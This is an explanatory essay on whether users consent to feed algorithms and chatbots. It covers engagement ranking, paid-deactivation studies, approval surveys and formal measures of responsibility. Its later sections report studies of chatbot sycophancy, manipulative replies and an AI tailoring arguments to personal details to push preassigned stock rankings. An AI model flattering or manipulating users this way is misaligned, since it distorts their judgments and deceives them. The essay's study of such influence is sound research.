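A chat log contains the user's requests, but people on a recommendation feed mostly just scroll, and the platform infers what they want from their behavior. To find out whether users want what the feed shows them, researchers have asked them about individual posts, paid them to stay off the platform, and asked how much they would value everyone on their campus logging off.

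### How a feed learns from behaviour

Most large feeds rank posts by predicted engagement. Twitter's algorithm in April 2023 predicted ten kinds, including whether a user would reply to a tweet, repost it or linger on it for two minutes, according to Milli, Carroll and colleagues (2023), in *Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media*. TikTok's predicted how long someone would watch a video and whether they would like it or comment. The process is a loop:

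1. The software predicts how likely the user is to react to each available post.
2. It combines these predictions into a score and shows the posts with the highest scores.
3. It records what the user does.
4. It uses that record to make the next predictions.

Suppose a feed counts one reply as worth ten likes. A user has a 30% chance of liking a friend's garden photo and a 1% chance of replying to it, so the photo scores 0.3 + 10 × 0.01 = 0.4. She has only a 2% chance of liking a post that insults her political party, but an 8% chance of replying, so that post scores 0.82 and appears first. She sends an angry reply. The software now estimates a 12% chance that she will reply to such posts, and the next insult scores 1.22. She would have to stop replying to break the loop, and she has no reason to do that unless she knows that angry replies raise the scores of such posts.

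The loop also has effects outside her own feed. Milli and colleagues point out that people tend to follow accounts the algorithm has shown them, and that writers may learn to produce whatever it promotes.

### Asking people about individual posts

Milli and colleagues recruited 806 Twitter users in February 2023. For each user, a browser extension collected the first ten tweets the algorithm had chosen and the ten most recent tweets from accounts the user followed. Participants saw both sets mixed in random order and said whether they wanted to see more tweets like each one. The differences below are in standard deviations.

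| | The algorithm's tweets compared with the most recent ones |
|---|---|
| Anger expressed by the writer | 0.47 higher |
| Writer's hostility to the other political side | 0.24 higher |
| Reader's opinion of political opponents afterwards | 0.17 lower |
| Wanting to see such tweets (all tweets) | 0.06 higher |
| Wanting to see such tweets (political tweets only) | 0.18 lower |

Overall, people slightly preferred the algorithm's choices to a list of recent tweets, so engagement ranking reflects what users want to some extent. It clearly failed on politics, however. The list of recent tweets is also a low standard to beat, since nobody has tried to make it good.

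Milli and colleagues built a third feed for each person from the ten tweets that person most wanted, out of roughly twenty collected. It was less angry and less partisan than the algorithm's feed. Almost all of the reduction came from removing tweets by the other political side and attacks on the reader's own side, while attacks on the other side stayed about as common as in the algorithm's feed. With only about twenty tweets to choose from, the pool may have included few civil ones from the other side.

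*Value misalignment in X's feed algorithm is a reflection of value tensions* (Epstein, Jahanbakhsh and colleagues, 2026) is a follow-up that looked at values instead of individual tweets. The researchers surveyed 715 users of X (formerly Twitter) about 19 basic values, such as humility and hedonism, and compared each user's algorithmic feed with the feed of accounts the user follows. Posts that conflicted with a user's values were more likely to reach the algorithmic feed than posts that matched them, according to Stanford's *How 'For You' feeds amplify outrage* (2026). This is weaker evidence of unwanted content than users' direct answers would be, because people sometimes want to read posts that offend their values, for example to follow what the other side is doing.

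In *Value Alignment of Social Media Ranking Algorithms* (2025), users chose how much weight their feeds gave to various values, and the resulting order of posts was uncorrelated with the order in their engagement-based feeds. Northwestern University (2026) reports a two-month trial of a feed that demoted toxic posts and the most prolific posters. Participants saw less toxic content and enjoyed the platform as much as before.

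### Young adults and the news

Kim, Buntain and Ciampaglia (2026), in *Understanding the Gap Between Stated and Revealed Preferences in News Curation*, studied Americans aged 18 to 24 who get news from social media. Participants had one minute to scroll through a mock feed of eight real Facebook posts and react as they normally would. They then divided ten coins among eight other posts of the same types, giving more coins to the types they wanted in an ideal feed. They gave significantly more coins to reliable sources than to unreliable ones, but had not engaged with them more.

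The study can't show how common this mismatch is, because its final sample was 20 people and Kim and colleagues had excluded four others who showed no mismatch. The criterion for a mismatch was also easy to meet. A participant only had to engage with a low-quality post and then give that type of content one coin or none, when even an equal split of ten coins over eight posts would give each post little more than one.

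The interviews are more useful. One participant had liked a single conspiracy post and was then shown many more. Another realised during the interview that the posts on their "For You" page were not always "something I care about or agree with". If a regular user needed an hour with a researcher to notice this, daily use of a feed is poor evidence that people know how it influences them.

Participants also ranked posts for an imaginary user of about their own age. Their rankings resembled an engagement-based ranking even less than a random order did. Four of the 20 were exceptions. Two deliberately thought like a company trying to keep people on its site. The other two wanted a trustworthy feed but didn't know which news outlets were reliable, so a feed that followed their instructions would have helped them little.

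### Tolerance and interest

A platform can find some of the content its users don't want without running a survey. In *Hesitation and Tolerance in Recommender Systems*, Zou, Sun and colleagues (2026) use "tolerance" to describe when someone opens a recommendation out of curiosity, carries on for a while and ends up uninterested. Most systems count the click as a success. In one of their surveys, with 2,879 valid responses, 59% of people said such episodes left them frustrated or feeling they had wasted their time.

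Zou and colleagues looked for tolerance in viewing data by comparing how much of each video a person watched with how much they usually watch. If someone who usually watches 60% of a video stops one at 20%, that video counts as tolerated. They tested this measure on a Chinese video service with tens of millions of users. In two trials, the ranking software treated tolerated videos as rejections, and in two others it treated them as weak signs of interest. Each trial lasted a week and changed the recommendations for 80,000 people.

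| Tolerated videos counted as | Change in users returning the next day | Change in time spent |
|---|---|---|
| Rejections (first trial) | +0.67% | −1.18% |
| Rejections (second trial) | +0.36% | −1.28% |
| Weak interest (first trial) | +0.15% | +0.03% |
| Weak interest (second trial) | +0.58% | −1.77% |

The paper gives no margins of error, and the daily changes in returning users ranged from −1.82% to +2.70%. Given that variation, none of the four gains can be distinguished from chance on its own, but the combined result for all 28 days probably can. People stayed for less time but came back more often, as Kleinberg and colleagues' model of a user with two minds would predict for a feed that had become less moreish.

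However, Zou and colleagues' measure cannot identify videos that people watch but wish they had abandoned, and this viewing matters most for consent. A student who watches prank clips to the end and is annoyed with herself at half past twelve is counted as interested in every one of them. The measure also wrongly counts someone as having merely tolerated a long video if they learn how to mend a puncture from its first minute and then leave to do it.

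### Paying people to use less

*Digital Addiction* (Allcott, Gentzkow and Song, 2021) reports the best-known attempt to measure unwanted use, a 2020 experiment with about 2,000 American adults recruited through Facebook and Instagram advertisements. The researchers installed an app on participants' phones to record their screen time. The study covered Facebook, Instagram, Twitter, Snapchat, YouTube and web browsers.

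Randomly chosen participants earned $2.50 for every hour they cut from their app use over three weeks. They cut it by 56 minutes a day, or 39%. This evidently weakened the habit, because after the payments stopped they still used the apps 19 minutes a day less than the control group for the first three weeks and 12 minutes less for the next three.

A separate, randomly assigned group could set daily time limits, which took effect the next day and in most cases couldn't be overridden on the spot. They weren't paid to set limits, but their use fell by 22 minutes a day, or 16%, over 12 weeks. On average, participants were willing to give up $4.20 to keep the limits for three weeks, which is hard to explain if they were happy with how much they used their phones.

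Both results measure people's unused ability to resist, but the limits are better evidence that the use was unwanted, because the people who set them cut their viewing without being paid. Most people will do less of something they enjoy if they are paid enough, so the 56 minutes may include a good deal of viewing that people liked but valued at less than $2.50 an hour.

The often-quoted estimate that self-control problems cause 31% of social media use comes from combining these results in a model. In the model, a self-control problem means using the apps more than one would have chosen in advance. Allcott and colleagues assumed that the limits removed such problems completely, so they treated the 22-minute reduction from the limits as the immediate effect of removing them. But using an app today increases the desire to use it tomorrow, so if the problem disappeared for good, use would keep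 falling as the habit faded. In the model, the eventual reduction is 48 minutes a day, or 31%. More than half of that reduction comes from the model's assumptions about habit rather than directly from the effect of the limits. Most of the alternative assumptions that Allcott and colleagues tried gave larger estimates.

The average also hides large differences between people. Allcott and colleagues' 2026 brief, also called *Digital addiction*, estimates that self-control problems add less than ten minutes of use a day for 22% of participants and more than 100 minutes for 13%. The brief acknowledges that the data predate the boom in short videos, and stresses that people can overuse a product and still get a lot out of it.

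Participants in the control group repeatedly predicted how much they would use the apps in the coming weeks, and on average their predictions were only 6.1 minutes a day too low, an error of about 4%. The researchers had just reminded them of their recent use, which must have helped. Even so, participants mostly foresaw the extra viewing, and many would have prevented it if they had had a tool that worked. People who pay for a way to stop themselves have given a fairly clear sign that they don't authorise the extra viewing, though a company could say that they accepted it knowingly.

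### Wishing that everyone would leave

Time limits can't help people whose reason for using an app is that everyone else does. Bursztyn, Handel and colleagues (2024), in *When Product Markets Become Collective Traps*, studied this problem with more than 1,000 American college students. They asked three questions about giving up TikTok or Instagram for four weeks:

- How much would you need to be paid to deactivate your account while everyone else carries on?
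- How much would you need if the researchers had also asked all the other participating students at your university to deactivate theirs for money?
- Would you pay, or need to be paid, to have all participating students deactivate, including yourself?

The students had reason to answer honestly. For the individual offers, the researchers drew a price at random and went ahead only if the student's answers showed that it was acceptable, so exaggerating could cost a student a good deal. They promised to carry out the mass deactivation if they could recruit two-thirds of the university's students, and participants put the chance of this at about 45% in the Instagram survey. Current users gave these answers on average:

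| | TikTok | Instagram |
|---|---|---|
| Payment needed to leave alone | $55 | $47 |
| Payment needed to leave when others are asked to leave too | $39 | $37 |
| Would pay for everyone to leave | $24 | $6 |
| Share who would rather everyone left | 60% | 46% |

The usual way to value a product is to ask what people would need to be paid to give it up. Bursztyn and colleagues argue that this goes wrong when other people's use makes life worse for anyone who abstains. If a world without the platform counts as zero:

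Individual surplus = value of using it − value of being left out

Market surplus = value of using it

A person is in a "product market trap" when her individual surplus is positive but her market surplus is negative. Compared with a world without TikTok, the average user is $24 worse off using it. Her individual surplus is $55, so if she were the only one to leave, she would be $79 worse off (24 + 55) than in that world. These figures are rough because a campus deactivation would not remove TikTok from the rest of the world.

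*Product market traps in social media*, a 2026 brief by Bursztyn, Handel and colleagues, reports that fear of missing out was the most common reason users gave for staying on a platform they wanted everyone to leave. It was the main reason for 40% of these TikTok users and 76% of these Instagram users. Only 5% of respondents wanted to live in a world without map apps, so the students surveyed weren't just expressing a dislike of phones. But some may have disapproved of what their classmates watch and would pay to stop it for their classmates' sake. Students also live unusually close together, and a forty-year-old might care much less about being left out.

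A student in this position knows what the app does and can delete it in ten seconds, so by most tests she uses it freely. But if she refuses to use it, she loses her place in her friends' conversations, and no setting can reduce that loss. She picks the best option she has but, like the judge who can't order a different investigation, has no say over what the options are.

### The controls people already have

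Nearly every feed gives users some way to resist it, such as a mute button, a "not interested" option or a time limit. Some platforms also offer a feed that ignores the user's past behaviour, and European Union law requires the largest ones to do so. It is hard to establish how many people use these tools. In surveys by Zou and colleagues, 65% of respondents said they mark unwanted products as "not interested", and 63% said they tell video apps to show them less of something. But the respondents came from a Chinese website for software developers, who probably know more about such buttons than most people. Milli and colleagues write that platforms keep ranking by engagement because they rarely observe such signals.

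YouTube's controls for rejecting recommendations may have little effect. In *Does This Button Work?* (2022), the Mozilla Foundation tested them with more than 20,000 volunteers, comparing people whose rejections reached YouTube with people whose rejections did not. Telling YouTube not to recommend a channel prevented 43% of unwanted recommendations, while "Not interested" prevented 11%. In Shirali's model, a single refusal is enough to retrain the algorithm, but at 11% a real user would have to refuse repeatedly.

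People also try to train feeds through their ordinary behaviour. Cen, Ilyas and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring Strategization in Recommendation*, gave participants a music player and varied what they were told about how it learned. Those told that it paid attention mainly to likes and dislikes used those buttons 1.9 times as much as those told that it went by listening time. Nearly half said that they also adjust their behaviour on real platforms, and some said that they ignore things they like so that they aren't swamped with them. A usage log would record this resistance as lack of interest. The study also shows that people respond when they know what an algorithm measures, which platforms could easily tell them.

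Switching to a feed without personalisation is a more drastic step. It lets people withdraw consent to future steering, but it may not undo the influence the feed has already had. Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues (2026), in *The political effects of X's feed algorithm*, randomly assigned active American users of X to an algorithmic or a chronological feed for seven weeks in 2023. People who moved from the chronological feed to the algorithmic one became more engaged and shifted towards more conservative positions. Science Media Centre Spain's *Study shows X's (Twitter) algorithm moves users towards more conservative political positions* (2026) reports that moving in the other direction had no comparable effect. This may be because people keep following the accounts they found through the algorithm, so it still influences what they see in their chronological feed.

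There are at least four possible explanations when few people use a control, though a platform will be tempted to conclude that the rest are satisfied. An experiment could tell these explanations apart by finding out what makes people start using the control.

| Why people might not use a control | What should increase its use |
|---|---|
| They like the feed as it is | Nothing |
| They don't know the control exists | Telling them about it |
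| It takes too much effort to find or set up | Putting it beside each post, or helping with the set-up |
| They think it makes no difference | Making it work, and showing them that it does |

Effort clearly explains some of it. A participant in the study by Kim and colleagues complained that the existing tools are hidden in the settings. The time limits in the 2020 experiment give a rough idea of how much this matters. At the start, nearly a quarter of participants said they were interested in setting limits on their apps. When the surveys walked people through setting them, 89% of those who had the tool used it, and 78% set limits strict enough to restrict their use and kept them into the final weeks. Allcott and colleagues expect that the tool would have had a smaller effect without this help. Participants may also have been trying to please the researchers, though few people would keep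 that up for 12 weeks. Phones already had built-in limits at the time, but users could dismiss them with a tap.

Satisfaction also explains why some people leave controls unused. About 42% of the same participants did not want to change how much time they spent on their phones, so for many of them an unused control is not a sign of helplessness.

### Whether to believe words or behaviour

Most of these studies rest on the assumption that what people say they want should sometimes override what their behaviour suggests. A sceptic can reply that when people are asked about their ideal feed, they describe what they would like to be interested in, such as long articles about water policy, and then go back to watching funny animal videos. On this view, their behaviour is the better evidence of what they want, and a feed that followed their stated wishes would be dull and soon lose most of its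 users.

There is reason to doubt that Kim and colleagues' study shows what people want for themselves, because participants designed a feed for an imaginary person, which invites them to say what other people ought to read. They built politically balanced feeds, whereas the tweets that Milli and colleagues' participants said they wanted for themselves came disproportionately from their own political side. People may well choose more balanced political content for others than for themselves.

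But the objection can't dispose of the experiments with money, because those measured behaviour too. Setting a time limit is an action, and so is giving up $4.20 to keep it. When a person sets a limit in the afternoon and wants to break it at midnight, both choices are equally real, and an appeal to "what people actually do" doesn't say which of them should count. Nor do people always exaggerate their discontent when answering is free. Only 33% of TikTok users told Bursztyn and colleagues that they would prefer a world without TikTok, but 60% put a negative value on it when money was involved. (For Instagram it was the other way round, at 57% and 46%.)

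Khosrowi and Beck (2026), in *Like It or Not*, argue that the field of recommender systems has no coherent account of how preference, choice and welfare are related. Designers commonly justify these systems by saying that they learn users' preferences and satisfy them, and that this makes people better off. According to Khosrowi and Beck, the field relies on old economic theories that behavioural scientists and philosophers have since undermined, so it is doubtful whether engagement data contain any information about the preferences that matter for welfare.

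This criticism seems right, and it applies to reformers too. Those who want to rank posts by stated preference need to explain why a survey answer should determine what is good for a person. The experiment on X makes this harder, because a feed that changes people's opinions can also change what they say they want from it.

Researchers can ask what a person has agreed to without first settling what would be best for her, because she can authorise a feed that is bad for her, just as she can authorise a risky operation. They could show people two lists, one of the posts that held their attention and one of the posts they said they wanted, and ask which list the feed should learn from. Kim and colleagues came close to this when they asked participants to explain the mismatch in their own answers. Many blamed the algorithm for promoting whatever provokes a reaction, but the researchers didn't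 ask them to choose what the feed should learn from.

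## Asking users whether they accept the influence

Researchers who infer consent from clicks, choices or time limits could also ask users directly whether they felt free, whether they approve of the influence, and whether they still approve after learning how it worked. Researchers can use the answers to distinguish users who decided to go along from those who never thought about it, which they can't do from a usage log. But people can report only what they noticed, and the influence may have shaped the opinions they give.

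### Approval surveys and the changed judge

The best-known surveys of this kind are about government nudges. In *Do Europeans Like Nudges?* (2016), Lucia Reisch and Cass Sunstein asked representative samples in six countries about 15 policies, such as calorie labels in restaurants. Strong majorities supported the kinds of nudge that democracies had adopted or were seriously considering, although support was markedly lower in Denmark and Hungary. Support was much weaker for subliminal messages in cinemas.

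Surveys about nudges measure whether citizens accept a policy. Respondents judge a short description of a nudge, without having just experienced it. A majority also can't consent for anyone else. If 80% of users approve of a feed that learns from their viewing, the other 20% still haven't authorised it.

Thaler and Sunstein proposed a more personal test in *Nudge* (2008), which is that a nudge should make people better off "as judged by themselves". One objection is that the influence may have changed their judgment. Suppose the man who quarrelled with his sister talks to a chatbot that takes his side. He decides that she was at fault and is grateful for the support. Had the chatbot challenged him, he might have apologised and been grateful for that instead. He would approve either way, so his approval can't show which chatbot was better for him.

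Sunstein largely conceded this in a 2018 article on the test. The test works well when people had clear preferences beforehand or are struggling with self-control, like the student who meant to watch for ten minutes. It gives no single answer when people would be content with either result, or when the nudge produced the preference they judge it by.

Preferences can also change without anyone steering them. Philosophers call a preference adaptive when a person has come to want only what is available, an idea Jon Elster made well known in *Sour Grapes* (1983). For example, a woman whose friends have all moved away might spend a winter of evenings with a chatbot and then sincerely say she prefers it to company. Her answer may reflect her lack of company more than any merit of the chatbot. A researcher would learn more by asking her again once she had somebody to see. Still, it would be a mistake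 to dismiss her answer outright, since making the best of one's circumstances is often sensible.

### Stock picks and personal details

A September 2026 experiment shows that people's opinion of an AI system may reveal little about its influence on them. For *Annie, Are You Okay?*, Rahman, Cowan and Desai (2026) recruited 240 Americans who had invested in shares before. Participants ranked three unnamed drug companies as long-term investments, using real market data and a short case for and against each. They then discussed the companies with OpenAI's GPT-5.4, which argued for its own ranking, and ranked them again. The researchers had chosen companies that were about equally good investments, so no ranking was correct.

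The software assigned the AI's ranking in advance, rotating through all six possible orders regardless of what the participant thought. In every conversation, the AI had the same evidence and followed the same six steps, from announcing its ranking to summing up. Rahman and colleagues independently varied whether the AI matched its tone to the participant's personality and whether it tied its arguments to the participant's values and circumstances, such as job, age, income and household. Each applied to half the participants.

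To measure movement, the researchers counted how many places the companies would have to shift to turn one ranking into another:

Movement towards the AI = distance before the conversation − distance after it

If the AI argues for the ranking A, B, C and a user first ranks the companies C, B, A, her starting distance from the AI's ranking is 4, because A and C are each two places off. If she ends with B, A, C, the distance falls from 4 to 2, so her movement is 2.

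Matching people's tone had no clear effect on their rankings. Using their personal details did:

| | Without personal details | With personal details |
|---|---|---|
| Changed their ranking | 35.0% | 59.2% |
| Average movement towards the AI | 0.98 | 1.48 |
| Felt influenced by the AI (1–7) | 4.46 | 5.20 |
| Quality of the replies (1–7) | 5.92 | 5.86 |
| AI's ranking was right (1–7) | 5.38 | 5.42 |
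| Would use it again (1–7) | 5.38 | 5.29 |
| Likeability (1–5) | 4.19 | 4.00 |
| Intelligence (1–5) | 4.26 | 4.18 |
| Trust in its performance (0–7) | 5.25 | 5.41 |
| Trust in its morals (0–7) | 4.98 | 5.05 |

Only the differences in the first three rows are statistically significant. Participants also rated how likely they were to invest in each company, though no real money was at stake. However, those ratings shifted towards the AI's favourite by about the same amount with or without personal details.

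Participants noticed the tailoring. On a seven-point scale of how far the AI's recommendations drew on their personal situation, those who got the tailored arguments averaged 5.57 and the others 3.39. Rahman and colleagues conclude that recognising an influence is not the same as resisting it. That seems right, since noticing clearly didn't cancel the effect. But participants rated the AI's influence only after they had ranked the companies again, so a person who changed her ranking and then said that the AI had influenced her may just have been reporting accurately. The researchers didn't vary whether people noticed, so the experiment can't show whether those who noticed would have changed their rankings even more if they hadn't.

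People who began further from the AI's ranking moved more towards it, even though they were less inclined to think that ranking right. Much of this was because they had further to move. As a share of the distance available, they moved no more than other people. Less experienced investors felt more influenced than experienced ones (5.14 against 4.29) and gained more confidence from the conversation. They also changed their rankings more often (52.0% against 38.6%), though after correcting for the number of tests, this difference could be due to chance.

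Although a person's age and income affect which investments suit her, tailoring the advice to them did not necessarily make it better, because the AI would have used the same details to argue for any of the six rankings. Participants learned this only in the debriefing, when they could also withdraw their data. The paper's main text does not mention asking them whether they approved of the influence or wanted their first ranking back.

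### What satisfaction scores miss

A company that ran the same test on its own product would probably see no warning in its satisfaction scores. An exploratory analysis suggested that any real difference was small for six of the seven opinion ratings, all except likeability. Ratings that change so little while the influence grows this much can't show that users accepted it.

*Invisible Saboteurs* (Bo, Kazemitabaar and colleagues, 2025) found a similar gap with sycophancy. In the study, 24 students tried to repair faulty machine-learning programs with the help of two chatbots, a sycophantic one that mostly confirmed their ideas and a corrective one that corrected them. With the corrective chatbot, students closed 49% of the performance gap between the faulty program and a repaired one. With the sycophantic chatbot they closed 5%, which is indistinguishable from no improvement. Yet they rated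 the two about equally helpful and reliable, though a study this small could miss modest differences.

Half the students noticed no difference between the chatbots, and only seven described a difference related to sycophancy. Others thought they were at fault. One believed they had done worse with the sycophantic chatbot because they had asked it uninformed questions. Users like this could give the chatbot the top rating while blaming themselves for its failings, and the company would count them as satisfied.

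Low scores can also be misleading. In Carro's *Flattering to Deceive* (2024), an early experiment with 100 people, participants who saw a model agree with false statements later reported trusting it less, but they had still relied on it 58% of the time.

More specific questions are better at revealing whether people notice flattery. In *The Social Sycophancy Scale* (2026), people rated chatbots designed to be very sycophantic 2.32 standard deviations higher on sycophancy than less sycophantic ones, a very large difference. The scale covers uncritical agreement, fawning and excitement. People who call a flattering chatbot "objective" may therefore still be able to describe its flattery when asked about it, but that doesn't show whether they accept it.

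### Users who notice and accept

Chandra and colleagues cite several studies in which some people who detected sycophancy became wary and others welcomed it. Shi, Xiao and colleagues (2025) give the clearest figures in *The Siren Song of LLMs*. They interviewed 34 regular chatbot users aged 18 to 29, who each read 11 pairs of replies. One reply in each pair was neutral, and the other had a manipulative feature such as flattery, fake credentials or unrequested product links. Participants recognised the manipulation in 310 of 374 cases, and in 57 of those (18%) they preferred the manipulative reply anyway.

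Preferences varied by type of influence. Only one of the 31 people who spotted the product links preferred that reply, compared with eight of the 25 who spotted the flattery. One participant described the flattery as "manipulating you, just not in a bad way". The counts are rough, because elsewhere the paper gives the number who spotted the flattery as 17. Participants were also choosing between replies to an imagined user, so they risked nothing by preferring the flattering one.

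Some people who appear to accept sycophancy have misunderstood it. Sun and Wang (2025), in *Be Friendly, Not Friends*, had 224 people discuss self-driving cars with a chatbot that either adapted to their opinion or stayed balanced. One man noticed that it agreed with him but thought this was because he was "making good points". Another thought it fine for an AI to adjust to users with valid arguments. Neither knew that the chatbot was instructed to side with them whatever they argued, so they weren't accepting the influence it actually had on them.

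Tone also affected how authentic people found a chatbot that adapted to their views. When the chatbot paid compliments, participants rated it less authentic if it adapted (3.55 out of 7) than if it stayed balanced (4.03). When its tone was neutral, they rated the adapting version more authentic (4.09 against 3.71). People who say they dislike a "yes man" may be objecting to the compliments and missing the agreement, which is more likely to mislead them.

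For *User Detection and Response Patterns of Sycophantic Behavior in Conversational AI*, Noshin, Ahmed and Sultana (2026) collected 3,600 posts and about 140,000 comments from a Reddit forum on ChatGPT. They estimate that 10% of the discussion was positive about sycophancy or related behaviour and 9% expressed serious concern. They counted these by matching word lists, a method that can easily count general praise of ChatGPT as praise of its flattery.

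The individual accounts are more informative. Some users wrote instructions telling ChatGPT to challenge them, or had learned to skip the compliments. One said they preferred a lot of affirmation. A user who knows how to turn flattery down and leaves it on by choice comes close to consenting. Others valued the validation during a crisis, when they may have had little else. One user had been sure that a project would succeed, but abandoned it after realising that this confidence came from flattery, and wrote, "I can't tell what's real anymore." A survey a month earlier would probably have recorded this user as very satisfied.

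### The campaign to keep GPT-4o

Few users have stated their approval of an AI system as strongly as those who campaigned to keep GPT-4o. OpenAI removed the model from ChatGPT in August 2025, when it launched GPT-5, and restored it after users objected. It retired GPT-4o from ChatGPT in February 2026 with about two weeks' notice. *The User Side of AI Model Lifecycles* (Wu, 2026) analysed 61,846 #keep4o posts on X from 6,270 accounts between August 2025 and March 2026.

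A language model sorted the posts by the reasons users gave, with up to two reasons per post. Of the 22,879 posts with a stated reason, 37% cited trust or a continuing relationship with the model, 31% its style or the quality of its replies, 29% users' rights and 28% the lack of an equivalent. These are shares of posts, not people, and the average account posted about ten times. Selecting posts by hashtag also leaves out people who were indifferent to the change or glad of it.

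These users had more information than most. They could compare GPT-4o with its successor, and OpenAI had publicly withdrawn an update to GPT-4o in April 2025 because it was too flattering. OpenAI had also said that GPT-5 reduced unhealthy emotional reliance. Many campaigners had presumably heard the case against GPT-4o and still wanted it.

Critics interpret the same devotion as a symptom. *Empathy Is Not What Changed* (2026) cites a researcher's warning that a model tuned to people's emotions can lead them to oppose its withdrawal, and suggests that the campaign was grief over a lost attachment rather than a rational assessment of what the new model lacked. This may be true of many campaigners. But if critics treat strong approval only as proof that the model captured its users, and weak approval as proof that users don't much care, no answer could count as endorsement.

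One way to avoid this trap is to look at the reasons people gave, because some depend less on attachment than others. In Wu's data, 2,284 posts objected only on grounds of users' rights. *Please, don't kill the only model that still feels human* (2026) found that some users had built GPT-4o into their work, and that losing the choice of model turned private grievances into protest. A user can demand that choice without endorsing everything the model does to her.

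The retirement also gave researchers an unusual chance to ask the same people for their opinion long after their last conversation with GPT-4o, when any direct influence should have weakened. Posting fell gradually after February, but that alone is weak evidence that they had changed their minds, because people also stop posting when they give up.

### Four times to ask

The same question can get different answers depending on when researchers ask it, and each time suits a different condition of consent.

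| When | What an answer can test | What may distort it |
|---|---|---|
| Before use | Whether the user authorises a described influence | Vague descriptions, overconfidence, wishful ideas about oneself |
| During use | Whether the user knows about the influence and is choosing to continue | The influence itself, and the interruption |
| Just after use | Whether the user noticed the influence and liked the experience | A wish to defend what one has just done |
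| After full disclosure and a delay | Whether the user endorses the influence | The wording of the disclosure, faded memories, people dropping out |

Only questions asked before or during the influence can establish consent, because nobody can authorise an influence after it has happened. Asking beforehand works best when people have a record of their behaviour to go on. Participants in Allcott and colleagues' phone study predicted their future use quite accurately after being reminded of their recent use. Asking people about their ideal feed, by contrast, may only reveal the kind of person they would like to be.

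Asking users a question during use interrupts the behaviour it is meant to measure. If an app asks a student at midnight whether she wants to keep watching, she may stop because of the question. Researchers can estimate this effect by asking only a random half of users.

A survey is not good evidence of whether someone could have resisted, whenever it is given, because people often don't know what they would have done with a better reason or an easier way out. "Did you feel free?" is a particularly weak question. The AI in the stock experiment regularly reminded participants that the decision was theirs, a technique linked to less resistance in earlier research. Participants who then said they had felt free might partly have been repeating what the AI had told them.

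The most promising test of endorsement is to disclose an influence to people and then ask whether they endorse it. No AI study appears to have fully debriefed people on an influence they had actually undergone and then asked this. The interviews by Shi and colleagues come closest. One participant found it heart-warming when a chatbot praised an imagined user for stopping their medication, but felt "deceived by the first answer" after reading a more responsible reply. However, the case was hypothetical, and the interviewers asked for the participant's reaction immediately.

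The wording of a debriefing can also affect participants' answers. If researchers call the experiment a study of manipulation, participants may disapprove because they think they are supposed to. Researchers could give half of them a neutral account of the same facts and see whether the answers differ. They could also ask for a decision in addition to an opinion. For example, Rahman and colleagues could have written to their participants a week later, explained that the software had picked the AI's ranking in advance, and offered them their original ranking back.

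## Dividing responsibility between user and system, in formal measures and in law

When someone follows an AI system's advice and comes to harm, other people will ask how far she was responsible. Suppose a bookkeeper relies on a date from a chatbot, and the tax office fines her client because the date was wrong. Whoever pays the fine, the chatbot made the error and the bookkeeper could have looked up the date.

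Causal responsibility concerns who or what contributed to an outcome, and how much. Blame also depends on what a person knew or should have known, and on what else they could have done. Legal liability is an obligation to pay or make amends, and it can arise without blame. For example, an employer usually has to pay for a delivery driver's careless driving, even if it chose the driver carefully.

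None of these is the same as consent, because a bookkeeper who never thought to check the date may deserve some blame without having authorised anything.

### Counting the changes that would have mattered

Two computer scientists, Chockler and Halpern (2004), in *Responsibility and Blame*, proposed a measure of causal responsibility that runs from 0 to 1:

Degree of responsibility = 1/(*k* + 1)

Here *k* is the smallest number of other things that would have to change before the outcome depended on this act. An act that didn't help cause the outcome scores 0.

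Their main example is an election with 11 voters. If the winner takes all 11 votes, no single voter could have changed the result. Five others would have to switch, making it 6 to 5, before one voter's choice could decide the election, so *k* is 5 and each voter's degree of responsibility is 1/6. If the vote was 6 to 5, *k* is zero and each of the six winning voters has a degree of responsibility of 1. Chockler (2016) reports in *Causality and Responsibility for Formal Verification and Beyond* that the measure roughly matches how people allocate responsibility.

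These numbers add up to 1.83 in the first election and to 6 in the second, so a jury that has to divide 100% among several parties can't use them directly as percentage shares. In the bookkeeper's case, either a correct date from the chatbot or a check by her would have prevented the late filing, so the chatbot's error and her failure to check both score 1.

The measure also depends on what counts as one act. Suppose that autoplay and a stream of notifications would each have been enough to keep the student watching until half past twelve. Each feature then scores only 1/2, because it makes a difference only if the other is removed, while the student, who could have closed the app, scores 1. A company could lower the score of every feature by adding more such features. Treating the company as a single actor that chose both features solves this and gives the company a score of 1. Halpern's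 later restatement, *Cause, Responsibility, and Blame* (2014), has a similar example in which one voter controls eight votes and another controls three. When both back the winner, the first has a degree of responsibility of 1 and the second 1/2.

### Blame and what people knew

Chockler and Halpern define the degree of blame as the degree of responsibility a person should have expected, given what she believed before acting. In their example, ten marksmen fire at a prisoner. One rifle holds live bullets, the rest hold blanks, and nobody knows which is which. The marksman with the live bullets has a degree of responsibility of 1 and the others have 0, but all ten have a degree of blame of 1/10.

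If the bookkeeper thinks that a date has a 2% chance of being wrong and files without checking, her degree of blame for a late filing is 0.02. If 100 bookkeepers each rely on the chatbot for one date, with the same 2% risk, and none of them checks, the chance that at least one files late is 1 − 0.98^100, or 87%. If they would have got the dates right without the chatbot, the company's degree of blame for at least one late filing is 0.87. The company can therefore expect a late filing even though each user's risk is small.

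Blame can also depend on what a person should have known. Chockler and Halpern describe a doctor whose patient dies after he prescribes a drug without knowing that it is dangerous for people with high blood pressure. Judged by what he actually believed, his degree of blame for the death is zero. A lawyer might argue that he should have known, since the danger is well documented, and by that standard his blame is high. Both sides in a dispute over AI can make the same argument. A company can say that everyone should know by now that chatbots make mistakes, and a user can say that the company should have known how rarely people check. The company is usually in the better position to know, because it has the logs.

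### How much of the decision came from the user

Chockler and Halpern's measure looks back at one event. Engineers who design a system want to know how much its human user will contribute on average, and Douer and Meyer (2018), in *The Responsibility Quantification (ResQu) Model of Human Interaction with Automation*, measure this with information theory. When the system gives advice and a person makes the final choice, the formula is:

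Human responsibility = H(choice, given the system's output) / H(choice)

H stands for entropy, the average uncertainty measured in bits. The denominator is an observer's uncertainty about the person's choices without any other information. The numerator is the uncertainty that remains once the observer knows what the system recommended. If none remains, the system's recommendation fully predicts the choice and the person's responsibility is zero.

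Suppose a chatbot answers yes-or-no questions and says yes half the time:

| What the user does | Human responsibility |
|---|---|
| Always follows the chatbot | 0 |
| Overrides one answer in ten, at random | 0.47 |
| Decides without regard to the chatbot | 1 |
| Always does the opposite | 0 |

The second row shows that the score isn't the share of decisions a person made for herself. In the last row, someone who defies every recommendation gets the same score as someone who obeys them all, because both are perfectly predictable.

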